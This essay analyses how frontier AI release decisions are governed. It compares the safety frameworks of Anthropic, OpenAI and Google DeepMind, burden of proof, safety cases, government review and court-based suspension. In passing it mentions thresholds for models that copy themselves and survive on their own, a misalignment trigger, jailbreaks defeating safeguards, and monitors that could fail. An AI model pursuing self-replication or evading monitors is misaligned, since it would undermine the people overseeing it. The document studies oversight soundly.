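A trigger can amount to a ban on release if the framework requires safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine of the twelve company policies it compares include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. Meta, for instance, committed to stop developing any model that reached its critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. A trigger's force depends largely on how precisely the framework describes the required safeguards, because a developer that only has to install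 "strong" protections will rarely conclude that its protections fall short.

### Fixing the consequence in advance

By the time a model is ready for its final tests, its developer has usually spent a great deal of money on it and may have a launch date in mind. Staff can then interpret a worrying result generously without being consciously dishonest. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues list protection against such motivated reasoning as one advantage of setting risk limits beforehand. They add that limits make a company more likely to act on its risk estimates and help it spend its safety budget consistently across dangers.

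Setting rules in advance also gives engineers time to prepare. In spring 2025, Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google thought a revision of the model might reach the critical level within months, and sped up its work on protections. Outsiders can also compare what a company does with the rules it wrote earlier.

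The main argument against fixing the consequence is that the rule may be tied to a bad proxy for risk. Anthropic once had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In October 2024 it demoted this to a "checkpoint" because it had concluded that the abilities it had described did not justify the stricter safeguards they would have triggered. The same revision dropped a rule requiring a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous threshold, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company considered the science of evaluations too immature to support a precise figure.

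A fixed list of dangers can also omit an important one. Anthropic's framework had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview did not require the company to limit access. Anthropic still held Mythos back from February to June, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

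Finally, an automatic consequence gives people a reason to influence the number that triggers it. Koessler and colleagues worry that risk thresholds would encourage companies to make their estimates artificially low. Suppose a test has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and the developer runs three independent versions of it. If the rule lets the developer rely on the most reassuring result, the chance of a miss rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the most worrying result counts, the chance falls to 0.3³, or 2.7%, but false alarms become more common. A rule-maker can reduce this problem by specifying which results count, but only for the tests the developer reports.

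Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform, but not determine, both release decisions and the choice of capability thresholds. They would give risk thresholds a larger role if risk estimates became more reliable. This is sensible while estimates are poor, but a company that only has to be "informed" by a limit can always cite some other reason for exceeding it. One remedy is to leave the release to judgement but fix in advance what must follow a worrying result. For instance, such a result could always require an outside review and a published explanation, whatever the company then decided.

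In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends rules that companies expect to revise. He compares early "if-then" commitments, which require a certain protection if a model gains a certain ability, to the first version of a software product. He argues that rigorous risk management could take decades to develop, so companies should start with rough rules, notice what goes wrong and improve them. On this view, critics should pay less attention to the lack of rigour than to how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they marked as open.

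Anthropic does well on the first of those measures, with eight revisions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. But a rule that changes every few weeks provides little of the predictability that was one reason for having it. The number of revisions also doesn't show whether a company changed its rule because it learned something about the risk or because it found the old rule inconvenient.

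### Three companies' frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie safeguards to what a model can do. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy.

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | A "Critical Capability Level" for misuse, machine-learning research or misalignment | One of four thresholds, covering known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research |
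| What follows | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | A review of the argument that the risk is manageable | A planned set of protections and a published account of the remaining risk |
| Who approves | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group and with oversight by a board committee | An internal governance body | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

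OpenAI loosened its release rule in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing high-risk models with appropriate protections. The change was smaller than this suggests, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. But the old framework set a ceiling on that remaining risk, while the new one requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" it. OpenAI's internal safety group now judges what is sufficient, and leadership can reject its recommendation.

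OpenAI also removed manipulation from the dangers it assesses under its *Preparedness Framework*, and said it would address manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring use. In May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) says the new document explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU, and that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation. The EU's code of practice requires developers to assess harmful manipulation, so a company may still have to examine a danger it has removed from its own list.

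Google DeepMind's definition of a dangerous level of weapons capability is closer to a risk threshold than most. A model reaches that level if it helps attackers with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Testers still have to translate this definition into tasks that a model can pass or fail.

Anthropic made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. For each threshold, the new version lists what the company plans to do regardless of other companies' actions, and separately what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that once AI can automate research, every frontier developer be able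 to protect its models against theft by top-tier states. Anthropic does not commit to meeting such recommendations alone.

Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. The report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The company also sets public safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but does not treat them as hard commitments. The policy has thus moved some way from using test results to trigger fixed requirements towards using them to inform an overall judgement.

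*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency, though Anthropic still largely reports on itself. Its reviewers thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not fulfill, but they feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calling the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and arguing that because Anthropic can change the text at any time, everything depends on trusting the company.

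That criticism is right about the safety goals but too sweeping about the procedures. Anthropic commits to publishing reports, briefing the trust that oversees its mission and sharing unredacted reports with at least 200 employees. Outsiders or employees could notice if it failed to do these things, but they would find it much harder to show that an argument for safety was not "strong" enough.

### Clauses about competitors

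Anthropic explained its rewrite by arguing that if one developer paused to add protections while others continued without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a narrower clause for the same problem, under which the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to Fortune, this could extend even to a model with "critical risk". OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The announcement is probably the most useful condition, because it would let outsiders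 see the company using the exception, while the other conditions would be harder for them to check.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in an earlier version of its framework, from February 2025. It warned that its adoption of the framework's protections might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

Anthropic has three commitments about competitors, and each calls for more caution in a particular situation.

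- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it must match their precautions on its own highly capable models or delay until it can.
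- If one competitor adopts a markedly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay.

None of these requires a delay when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then. It must get explicit approval from its board and its oversight trust if a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the risk anyway. This makes the argument harder to use casually, though both bodies are part of the company's governance and face the same competition.

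### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose testers examine 100 models and find convincing evidence that 5 are dangerous and 60 are safe, but inconclusive evidence on the other 35. If anyone who wants to restrict a model has to prove that it is dangerous, 5 models stay off the market, whereas 40 stay off if developers have to prove that their models are safe.

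The rule therefore matters most when tests settle least, as they did for Claude Mythos 5 and the lower of Anthropic's weapons thresholds.

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) contrast two positions on who should bear the burden of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will need to show that a model is dangerous before they intervene, and so wants tests that would persuade them. One example is a randomised trial of whether people without training could make a biological weapon with the model's help. Researchers could start from this ideal and work backwards to a practical test. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety".

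The case for putting the burden of proof on the developer, as Miotti and Wasil propose, is that the developer profits from the release, knows the model best and can pay for tests, while a mistake could hurt people who had no say. If outsiders had to prove a model dangerous, the developer would also benefit from not looking for dangers. The case against is that nobody can prove a general-purpose system harmless in every use, so a strict enough demand for proof would keep almost every model off the market, including those that would help defenders or doctors. Since evaluations alone cannot certify a system as safe, the developer would also need other kinds of evidence.

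### Safety cases

One way to meet that burden is with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators in industries such as nuclear power and aviation already write them. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. They consider the method promising for both companies and regulators, but think it needs more work before it can substantially inform decisions about frontier AI.

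A report of test scores leaves readers to work out what the scores imply. In a safety case, the developer must state the claim it wants people to accept, such as "public access to this model will not significantly raise the chance of a biological attack", and connect each piece of evidence to it. This also shows how the supporting claims combine. Suppose there are three independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. If the argument needs all three, the probability that it holds is 0.95³, or about 86%. If any one is enough, because each describes a separate barrier to an attack, the probability is 1 − 0.05³, or about 99.99%. A reviewer who sees only three reassuring results can't tell which calculation applies. The second figure also depends heavily on the claims being independent, and they aren't if one jailbreak can defeat all three barriers.

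Since October 2024, Anthropic has asked for an affirmative case that a model is far enough from a dangerous threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance. Its 2026 policy extends the idea to safeguards. The company found it too rigid to list the exact controls that future models will need, so it now recommends that developers make a strong argument about the remaining risk. But it concedes that one company's idea of a good argument may differ greatly from another's, and it thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether such arguments are adequate.

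### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied its "ASL-3" standard for the first time. The standard is a set of protections against the theft of a model's weights and against jailbreaks that would help people make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that its new model had reached the threshold requiring these protections, though it had not established that the model had done so.

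Anthropic's decision placed the burden of proof on the claim that the weaker safeguards were enough, but not on the claim that the model was safe to release. Because the evidence was inconclusive, Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards. This precaution had relatively minor drawbacks, mainly engineering work and some wrongly blocked requests. If the same doubt had automatically led to a ban, the company would have had a much stronger incentive to conclude that it could rule out the danger.

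The episode also shows how a company can change a rule shortly before it applies. In 2023 Anthropic promised that before it reached ASL-3, it would define the next level, ASL-4, and the tests that would give warning of it. Its changelog records that it dropped this commitment in March 2025, on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not fall into distinct levels. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic then released Opus 4 without having kept the original promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had since defined the relevant ability thresholds.

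On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic also stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. That may well be right, but narrowing a standard a week before first having to meet it invites the suspicion that the deadline influenced the reasoning, which an advance commitment is supposed to prevent.

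### Evidence before regulation

Governments face the same question about the burden of proof when they decide whether to regulate. Some opponents of new rules call for evidence of harm first, in the name of evidence-based policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts the value of evidence but argues that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks, especially new or hard-to-measure ones. It also notes that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Much of the evidence about AI comes from the companies that governments would regulate, and those companies can choose what to study and disclose.

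"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes that governments begin with rules that produce evidence. It sets out 15 goals for such rules and finds that all seven jurisdictions it examines, including the United States, China and the EU, could do more to meet them.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that scientific evidence should be central to shaping policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Their proposals include encouraging tests before release, making companies more open about their safety practices, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

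The two groups are closer than the titles of their papers suggest, since both reject the idea that a government should wait passively for proof. The main difference is that Casper and colleagues worry more that a demand for evidence will become an excuse for delay, while Bommasani and colleagues worry more that policy will follow hype.

Their common ground suggests that the evidence required for a measure should depend on how burdensome it is. A duty to test a model and publish the results is a relatively light burden and can be lifted later, so a plausible risk is enough to justify it. Keeping a useful model off the market is a much heavier burden and should require stronger evidence, which may never appear without the duty to test and publish. The exception is irreversible harm, such as the publication of dangerous weights, because direct evidence might come only after the harm had happened.

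### A threshold met by forecast

Frameworks tied to test results give little guidance on how to act on a forecast, but Anthropic's policy allows a forecast to trigger its threshold for automated AI research. The company considers this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes *or expects* AI progress at twice the earlier rate, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

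Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, effective computing grows by a factor of 9 a year. At twice the rate, it would grow by a factor of 9², or 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because research also depends on computing power and other inputs.

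On 5 November 2026 METR published an estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic had given METR internal data and staff interviews, then redacted much of the evidence from the public version. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and defended the redactions as a way to avoid showing others how to go faster.

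Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold. It based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on evaluations or other observations of current models.

A good reason to let a forecast count is that, if progress did double, a company might have too little time to build protections between a clear test result and a much more dangerous model. But a forecast is harder to check than a score, and the word "expect" gives a company discretion over whether to act. Another developer with the same data could expect the trend to slow and do nothing.

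Meeting the threshold did not bar a release either. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.2 the day before the filing. Once the threshold is met, the policy calls for ambitious security projects, comprehensive records of AI development and outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. Some of the stricter duties apply only to a model that has crossed the threshold. Because Anthropic based its statement on future models, it is unclear whether any existing model has done so.

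### The training delay of November 2026

At the end of the month, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and better security for its weights. Amodei adds, in the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, that no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

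Rules tied to a model's test results are poorly suited to this decision because the model did not exist yet. Evaluators can test its predecessors, but someone still has to judge how much more capable the next model will be. If training itself creates a risk, for example because thieves could steal the weights before testing is finished, a rule that applies only at release comes too late. Anthropic's leaders were more cautious here than any test result required, and advocates of fixed rules need to allow for such caution.

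Leaders can end a voluntary delay as freely as they began it. Tech Trenches, a software engineering blog, points out that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that the company alone decides when its protections are good enough. The blog accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. But no outsider can tell whether the delay achieved its purpose.

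Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a related criticism of earlier slowdowns in September. He told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that companies should use the time to install serious preventive controls. A rule for such pacing might require an outside evaluator to confirm that a company met a set security standard before training began. The rule would have to specify the standard in advance, which risks choosing a bad proxy for security, but it would not depend on one company's willingness to fall behind.

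### Whether the decision-makers understand the case

Most frameworks leave the final judgement to a few executives, who may have days to absorb hundreds of pages. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that a safety case used to be good evidence that its writers understood the system. That is no longer safe to assume, because companies work under time pressure and can use AI to generate a coherent-looking argument that nobody has fully thought through.

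Under one proposal, whoever approves a release would have to show that they understand four things: the decision itself, why it is framed that way, the system in its setting, and the argument that it is safe. They would have to show that they can explain each one, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. An executive who had read that a monitoring system catches most attacks might have to predict what would happen if the monitor failed for a day, or name the finding that would overturn the safety argument. The person would also keep a list of what they did not understand and state whether it mattered.

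Nobody can master every detail, so the proposal allows justified reliance on experts. It also accepts simplifications that are "true enough" for the decision, as long as someone has identified them and explained why they are acceptable. For example, a company might treat its monitor and its access controls as independent, provided it has considered how one attacker could defeat both.

Barrett and colleagues applied the method to an invented robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for machines that work beside people. Trying to justify their understanding led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument, so in this example the method helped improve the safety case as well as document it. They also found that such a company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying frontier model, which developers do not currently provide.

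The proposed tests of an individual's understanding have not yet been tried on anyone, so no one knows whether they would distinguish an executive who understands the argument from one who has rehearsed the answers. A developer that adopted them would need to decide in advance what happens if its chief executive fails.

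## Who has the right to decide

An executive could understand a model's dangers thoroughly and might still have no right to expose other people to them. Knowing the most about a risk, having legal power over it and having the right to impose it on others are separate things, and in medicine they often belong to different people. A surgeon knows the dangers of an operation best, the hospital has the power to let it go ahead, and the patient has the right to refuse it. With a frontier model, the developer usually has both the knowledge and the legal power. Everyone whom a failure could hurt is in the patient's position, but most of them have never had a say in the decision.

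Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others. Developers, evaluators, governments, courts, legislatures and the public all have some claim to this right, and the laws and bills of 2026 divide the release decision among them in different ways.

### Expertise and authority

Even if evaluators knew better than anyone else whether a company should release a model, that alone would not give them the right to decide. The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing better to having authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A dietitian may know what a neighbour ought to eat, but has no right to control the neighbour's diet. That right has to come from something else, such as the neighbour's consent or a fair procedure that gives everyone affected a voice.

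Technical experts' knowledge also covers only part of the decision. The British and Dutch limits on large accidents differ greatly, and even an expert virologist has no special insight into which is right.

The reply is that authority without expertise is also dangerous. The philosopher Jason Brennan gives the example of a defendant whose jury ignored the evidence. The defendant has a serious complaint, even if the court chose the jurors properly. People harmed by a release could have the same complaint about a lawful regulator that never understood the tests.

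A regulator that lacks expertise can also fall under the influence of the industry it oversees, because it relies on that industry for information and staff. Few people understand frontier models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out its AI law, notes that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's emergency services office, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't show that the report is biased, but they do show how often the same people may move between overseeing companies and working for them.

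Expertise does not give anyone the right to decide, but someone who has that right can still use it badly by ignoring the experts. A legitimate decision-maker therefore must get its authority from something other than expertise, and it has a duty to hear the evidence. When it may overrule the experts remains an open question.

### Aducanumab

Drug regulators had decades of experience with formal trials and outside advisers when they faced that question in 2021 over aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two identically designed trials early because an interim analysis predicted failure. A later analysis with more data found that patients on the high dose declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other.

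In November 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked its advisory panel whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten advisers voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

The FDA approved the drug the following June through "accelerated approval", an option it had not put to the panel. This allows the FDA to accept an effect on a biological marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, provided that the company runs a further trial. The FDA judged that aducanumab met this standard because it clears amyloid plaques from the brain. Three of the advisers resigned. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, largely limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and in 2024 Biogen announced it was giving up the drug.

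The advisers had the expertise, but Congress had given the FDA the power to approve drugs, so the agency could lawfully overrule them. Someone could defend that decision as a value judgement, since patients with a fatal disease and few treatments might reasonably accept weaker evidence. But that defence works only if the FDA was openly lowering the standard of evidence, not if it was claiming that the evidence was stronger than its advisers thought.

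Outsiders could have this argument because the panel had voted in public on a written question. They knew the experts and the authority disagreed, and Medicare could consider that disagreement in its own decision. If evaluators advise a government privately about an AI model, a similar disagreement may never become public.

### Developers

A developer has watched its model throughout training and can test versions that outsiders never see. It can also act within hours if something goes wrong. If the model causes harm, the developer may have to pay compensation and will probably lose customers, so it has a financial reason to be careful.

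Liability gives companies the least reason for caution about the largest disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a company with $300 billion in assets is considering a release with a 1% chance of causing $3 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $30 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most 1% of its assets, or $3 billion. If it expects to earn $10 billion from the release, going ahead is profitable even though the expected damage is three times that amount. In practice, liability is often an even weaker deterrent, since victims would have to show in court that the model caused their losses.

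Developers can still choose well despite a conflict of interest. Anthropic, for example, held back Claude Mythos Preview when no rule required it to. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) accepts that many regard this as responsible, but objects that it left a decision affecting the public to a few executives. A different chief executive could have chosen differently, and the public would have had no more say in the decision.

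The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 mostly leaves this arrangement in place. Besides the outside auditor and the board committee, it calls for controls on each model and an internal team to check them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies understood they "have to self-police", according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

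The outside auditor could make a company's account of its controls more trustworthy. But confirming that the controls work as designed does not settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and under the accord nobody outside the company can stop a release. Two weeks before the signing, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had written to Senate leaders asking for a stronger arrangement, in which the government, not AI companies, would set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026).

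### Evaluators

Outside evaluators do not earn money from a launch and can compare models from several companies. They would have the best claim to decide if technical skill and financial independence from the launch were enough.

External evaluators are often not fully independent of the companies whose models they test. Hatheway notes that OpenAI and Anthropic give METR access to test models before release, and that METR uses computing credits from the companies it works with. Organisations without such relationships often cannot get full access. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for its next assignment has a reason to be tactful, even if it never alters its findings.

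A fully independent evaluator would still lack a mandate, and its staff may have strong views about how much risk is tolerable. Many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculating likely consequences. Its supporters generally favour slowing AI development. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that those ties had threatened to make outside evaluation unacceptable to the Trump administration, and that its former AI adviser David Sacks dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". A reviewer's politics cannot make a well-run test wrong, but they are a fair reason to object if the reviewer also decides how much risk everyone else must accept or avoid.

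In a 2024 statement, Britain's AI Safety Institute declined to designate AI systems as "safe" or to take responsibility for companies' release decisions. It did not guarantee that its feedback was accurate. The institute could not test every model, so it chose those likely to be most dangerous, based on factors such as the computing power used in training and how widely available they would be. It kept the details of its methods confidential so that developers could not tailor their models to the tests.

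The disclaimer fits the institute's mandate, since no law had given it power over releases. But the institute still has influence, because many people will be reassured if a developer announces that the British government tested its model, despite the disclaimer. By Douglas's reasoning about scientific advice, the institute can disclaim the release decision but is still responsible for how carefully it tests and how clearly it reports what it did not test.

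Experts think highly of outside evaluation. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. Respondents rated how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk if providers of large general-purpose models adopted it.

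| Measure | Agreement across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Audits by third parties before release | 62–87% |
| Outside review of how companies test for dangerous abilities | 63–83% |
| Red lines set by a third party that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |

The last row comes closest to the question of who should decide, and a majority supported the measure for every risk. But respondents were judging whether it would work rather than whether a third party would have the right to impose it. Uuk and colleagues also asked them to assume that the law would require each measure and competent regulators would oversee it. Only about six of the 76 respondents worked in industry, which the researchers list as a limitation. Three of the researchers, including the lead, were at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules.

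### Governments

A national government can claim authority from its voters, who can remove it. It also has information that no company can get, such as secret intelligence that a hostile state is looking for a particular kind of help. But officials may use their power over releases for political ends, and secrecy may hide that they are doing so.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 relied on both of the government's advantages. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release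 it to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

On paper, the order gives the government early access to models but explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence or any other requirement for government permission to release them. Companies may still face strong pressure to take part. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden, says that companies which decline could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. Ten days after the order, the government used a separate power, export control, to halt access to Anthropic's newest models.

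The White House has kept the resulting review framework secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts that security review before release is reasonable, but distinguishes governance, which requires published thresholds, time limits, clear outcomes and accountability, from discretion, which depends on relationships and often on politics. De Mooy points out that export-control rules have long included published technical limits, such as the key length of encryption software, so that companies could tell whether the rules applied to them. The government could still keep its assessment methods classified.

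De Mooy also proposes that a company be free to release its model when the review period ends, unless the government cites a legal power to restrict it and gives its reasons. A developer could appeal to a different authority. This would put the burden of proof on the government, which protects well against political abuse but is risky if reviewers are short of staff, since a dangerous model could be released simply because they ran out of time.

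A column in Semafor defends the secrecy, arguing that the science is too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe. On this view, the review mainly gives the government a head start in preparing cyber defences and attacks, and it would want to keep those preparations private anyway. That is a good reason to classify the findings, but a weaker reason to hide which models are subject to review or how a developer can challenge a decision. If the head start is the review's only purpose, the public should not treat a model that has been through it as approved.

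The NSA director both helps set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside expert to catch mistakes, and proposes independent assessment by federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money. Officials would still make the final decision. This arrangement would resemble the one between the FDA and its panel, especially if the government had to disclose when it rejected the assessors' advice.

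### Courts

A court lets the company answer the case against it and requires the government to give its reasons to someone outside the executive branch. This guards against political discretion, but a hearing takes time and a judge may have little technical knowledge.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico revealed on 16 October 2026, would leave the final decision to the courts. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators would have to notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment that found an imminent risk of a listed kind. The department could then ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model. Neither Commerce nor any other agency could suspend it.

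Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft bill's design in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so the law should guard against its abuse, and that courts already act quickly in workplace and chemical emergencies. Cimino also accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power. Mowshowitz replied that frontier AI could cause irreversible harm, so the government should be able to suspend a model first and argue about it afterwards.

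The formula for the cost of errors helps to clarify this dispute. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, D the expected harm for each day that a dangerous model stays available, and S the daily loss from suspending a safe one. If the hearing takes t days, leaving the model available costs p × D × t on average, and suspending it first costs (1 − p) × S × t. Suspension first is the cheaper choice when

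p > S / (S + D)

The length of a court hearing shouldn't affect whether a model is suspended until the ruling. A longer hearing increases the expected losses from suspending a safe model and from leaving a dangerous one available in the same proportion. If a wrongful suspension costs $50 million a day and a real danger would cause $1 billion in expected harm a day, suspension has the lower expected loss when the probability of danger is above about 5%. At a probability of 20%, leaving the model available for ten days would cause $2 billion in expected harm, while suspending it would have an expected cost of $400 million.

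American civil trials usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, a cutoff of 50%. A judge who applied that standard here would leave the model available. But judges who decide urgent requests normally also weigh the harm each outcome would do, which could bring them close to the lower cutoff. As Mowshowitz acknowledges, under workplace safety law a court can even issue a temporary order before the employer receives notice. The wording of the legal standard therefore matters at least as much as whether a judge or an official applies it.

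The calculation assumes that harm builds up steadily. Mowshowitz's objection is strongest when it does not, for instance if an attacker could use a model to start an epidemic on the first day. A hearing a week later would be too late to prevent it. Courts also need someone else to set the legal limits they enforce, because a judge can decide whether the evidence meets a limit but has no special authority to choose one.

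### Legislatures and the affected public

The people who would bear the risk seem to have the strongest claim to decide whether to accept it. But requiring every person's consent is impossible in practice, because one person could veto a release that might help billions. Blocking a release also affects people without their consent, including patients who might have benefited from a drug the model would have helped find. A more workable form of consent is for elected representatives to set the rules after a public debate, with the chance to change them later.

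Voters and legislators often know little about what a model can do, partly because companies and agencies withhold the details. Public opinion is also an imprecise guide. In an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Eastland cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter AI guardrails. Neither article gives a sample size. In an exit poll from the November elections, 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined AI with data centres, so the 56% includes people who were mainly worried about a data centre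 near their home.

These answers suggest strong support for more control over AI, but none of the questions were about who should decide whether a company may release a model. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want Congress, an independent agency or a court to slow it down. In a better survey, respondents would read about a model with known risks and benefits, then choose between these bodies. They would also say whether they would accept a decision they disagreed with, which is closer to what legitimacy means.

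A national legislature represents only some of the people an AI model's release could affect, which limits its claim to decide. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so even a perfectly democratic decision in Congress would leave out most of those a pandemic could reach. Governments have recognised this problem but have not solved it. Raman and colleagues recount that in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU announced that they intended to define thresholds for intolerable risk before the next AI summit. The governments did not agree on any thresholds at that summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

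### Who sets the acceptance criteria

Whoever writes the criteria for acceptable risk makes much of the release decision before anyone tests a model. Under the main laws and proposals, developers write more of these criteria than the arguments about legitimacy would suggest.

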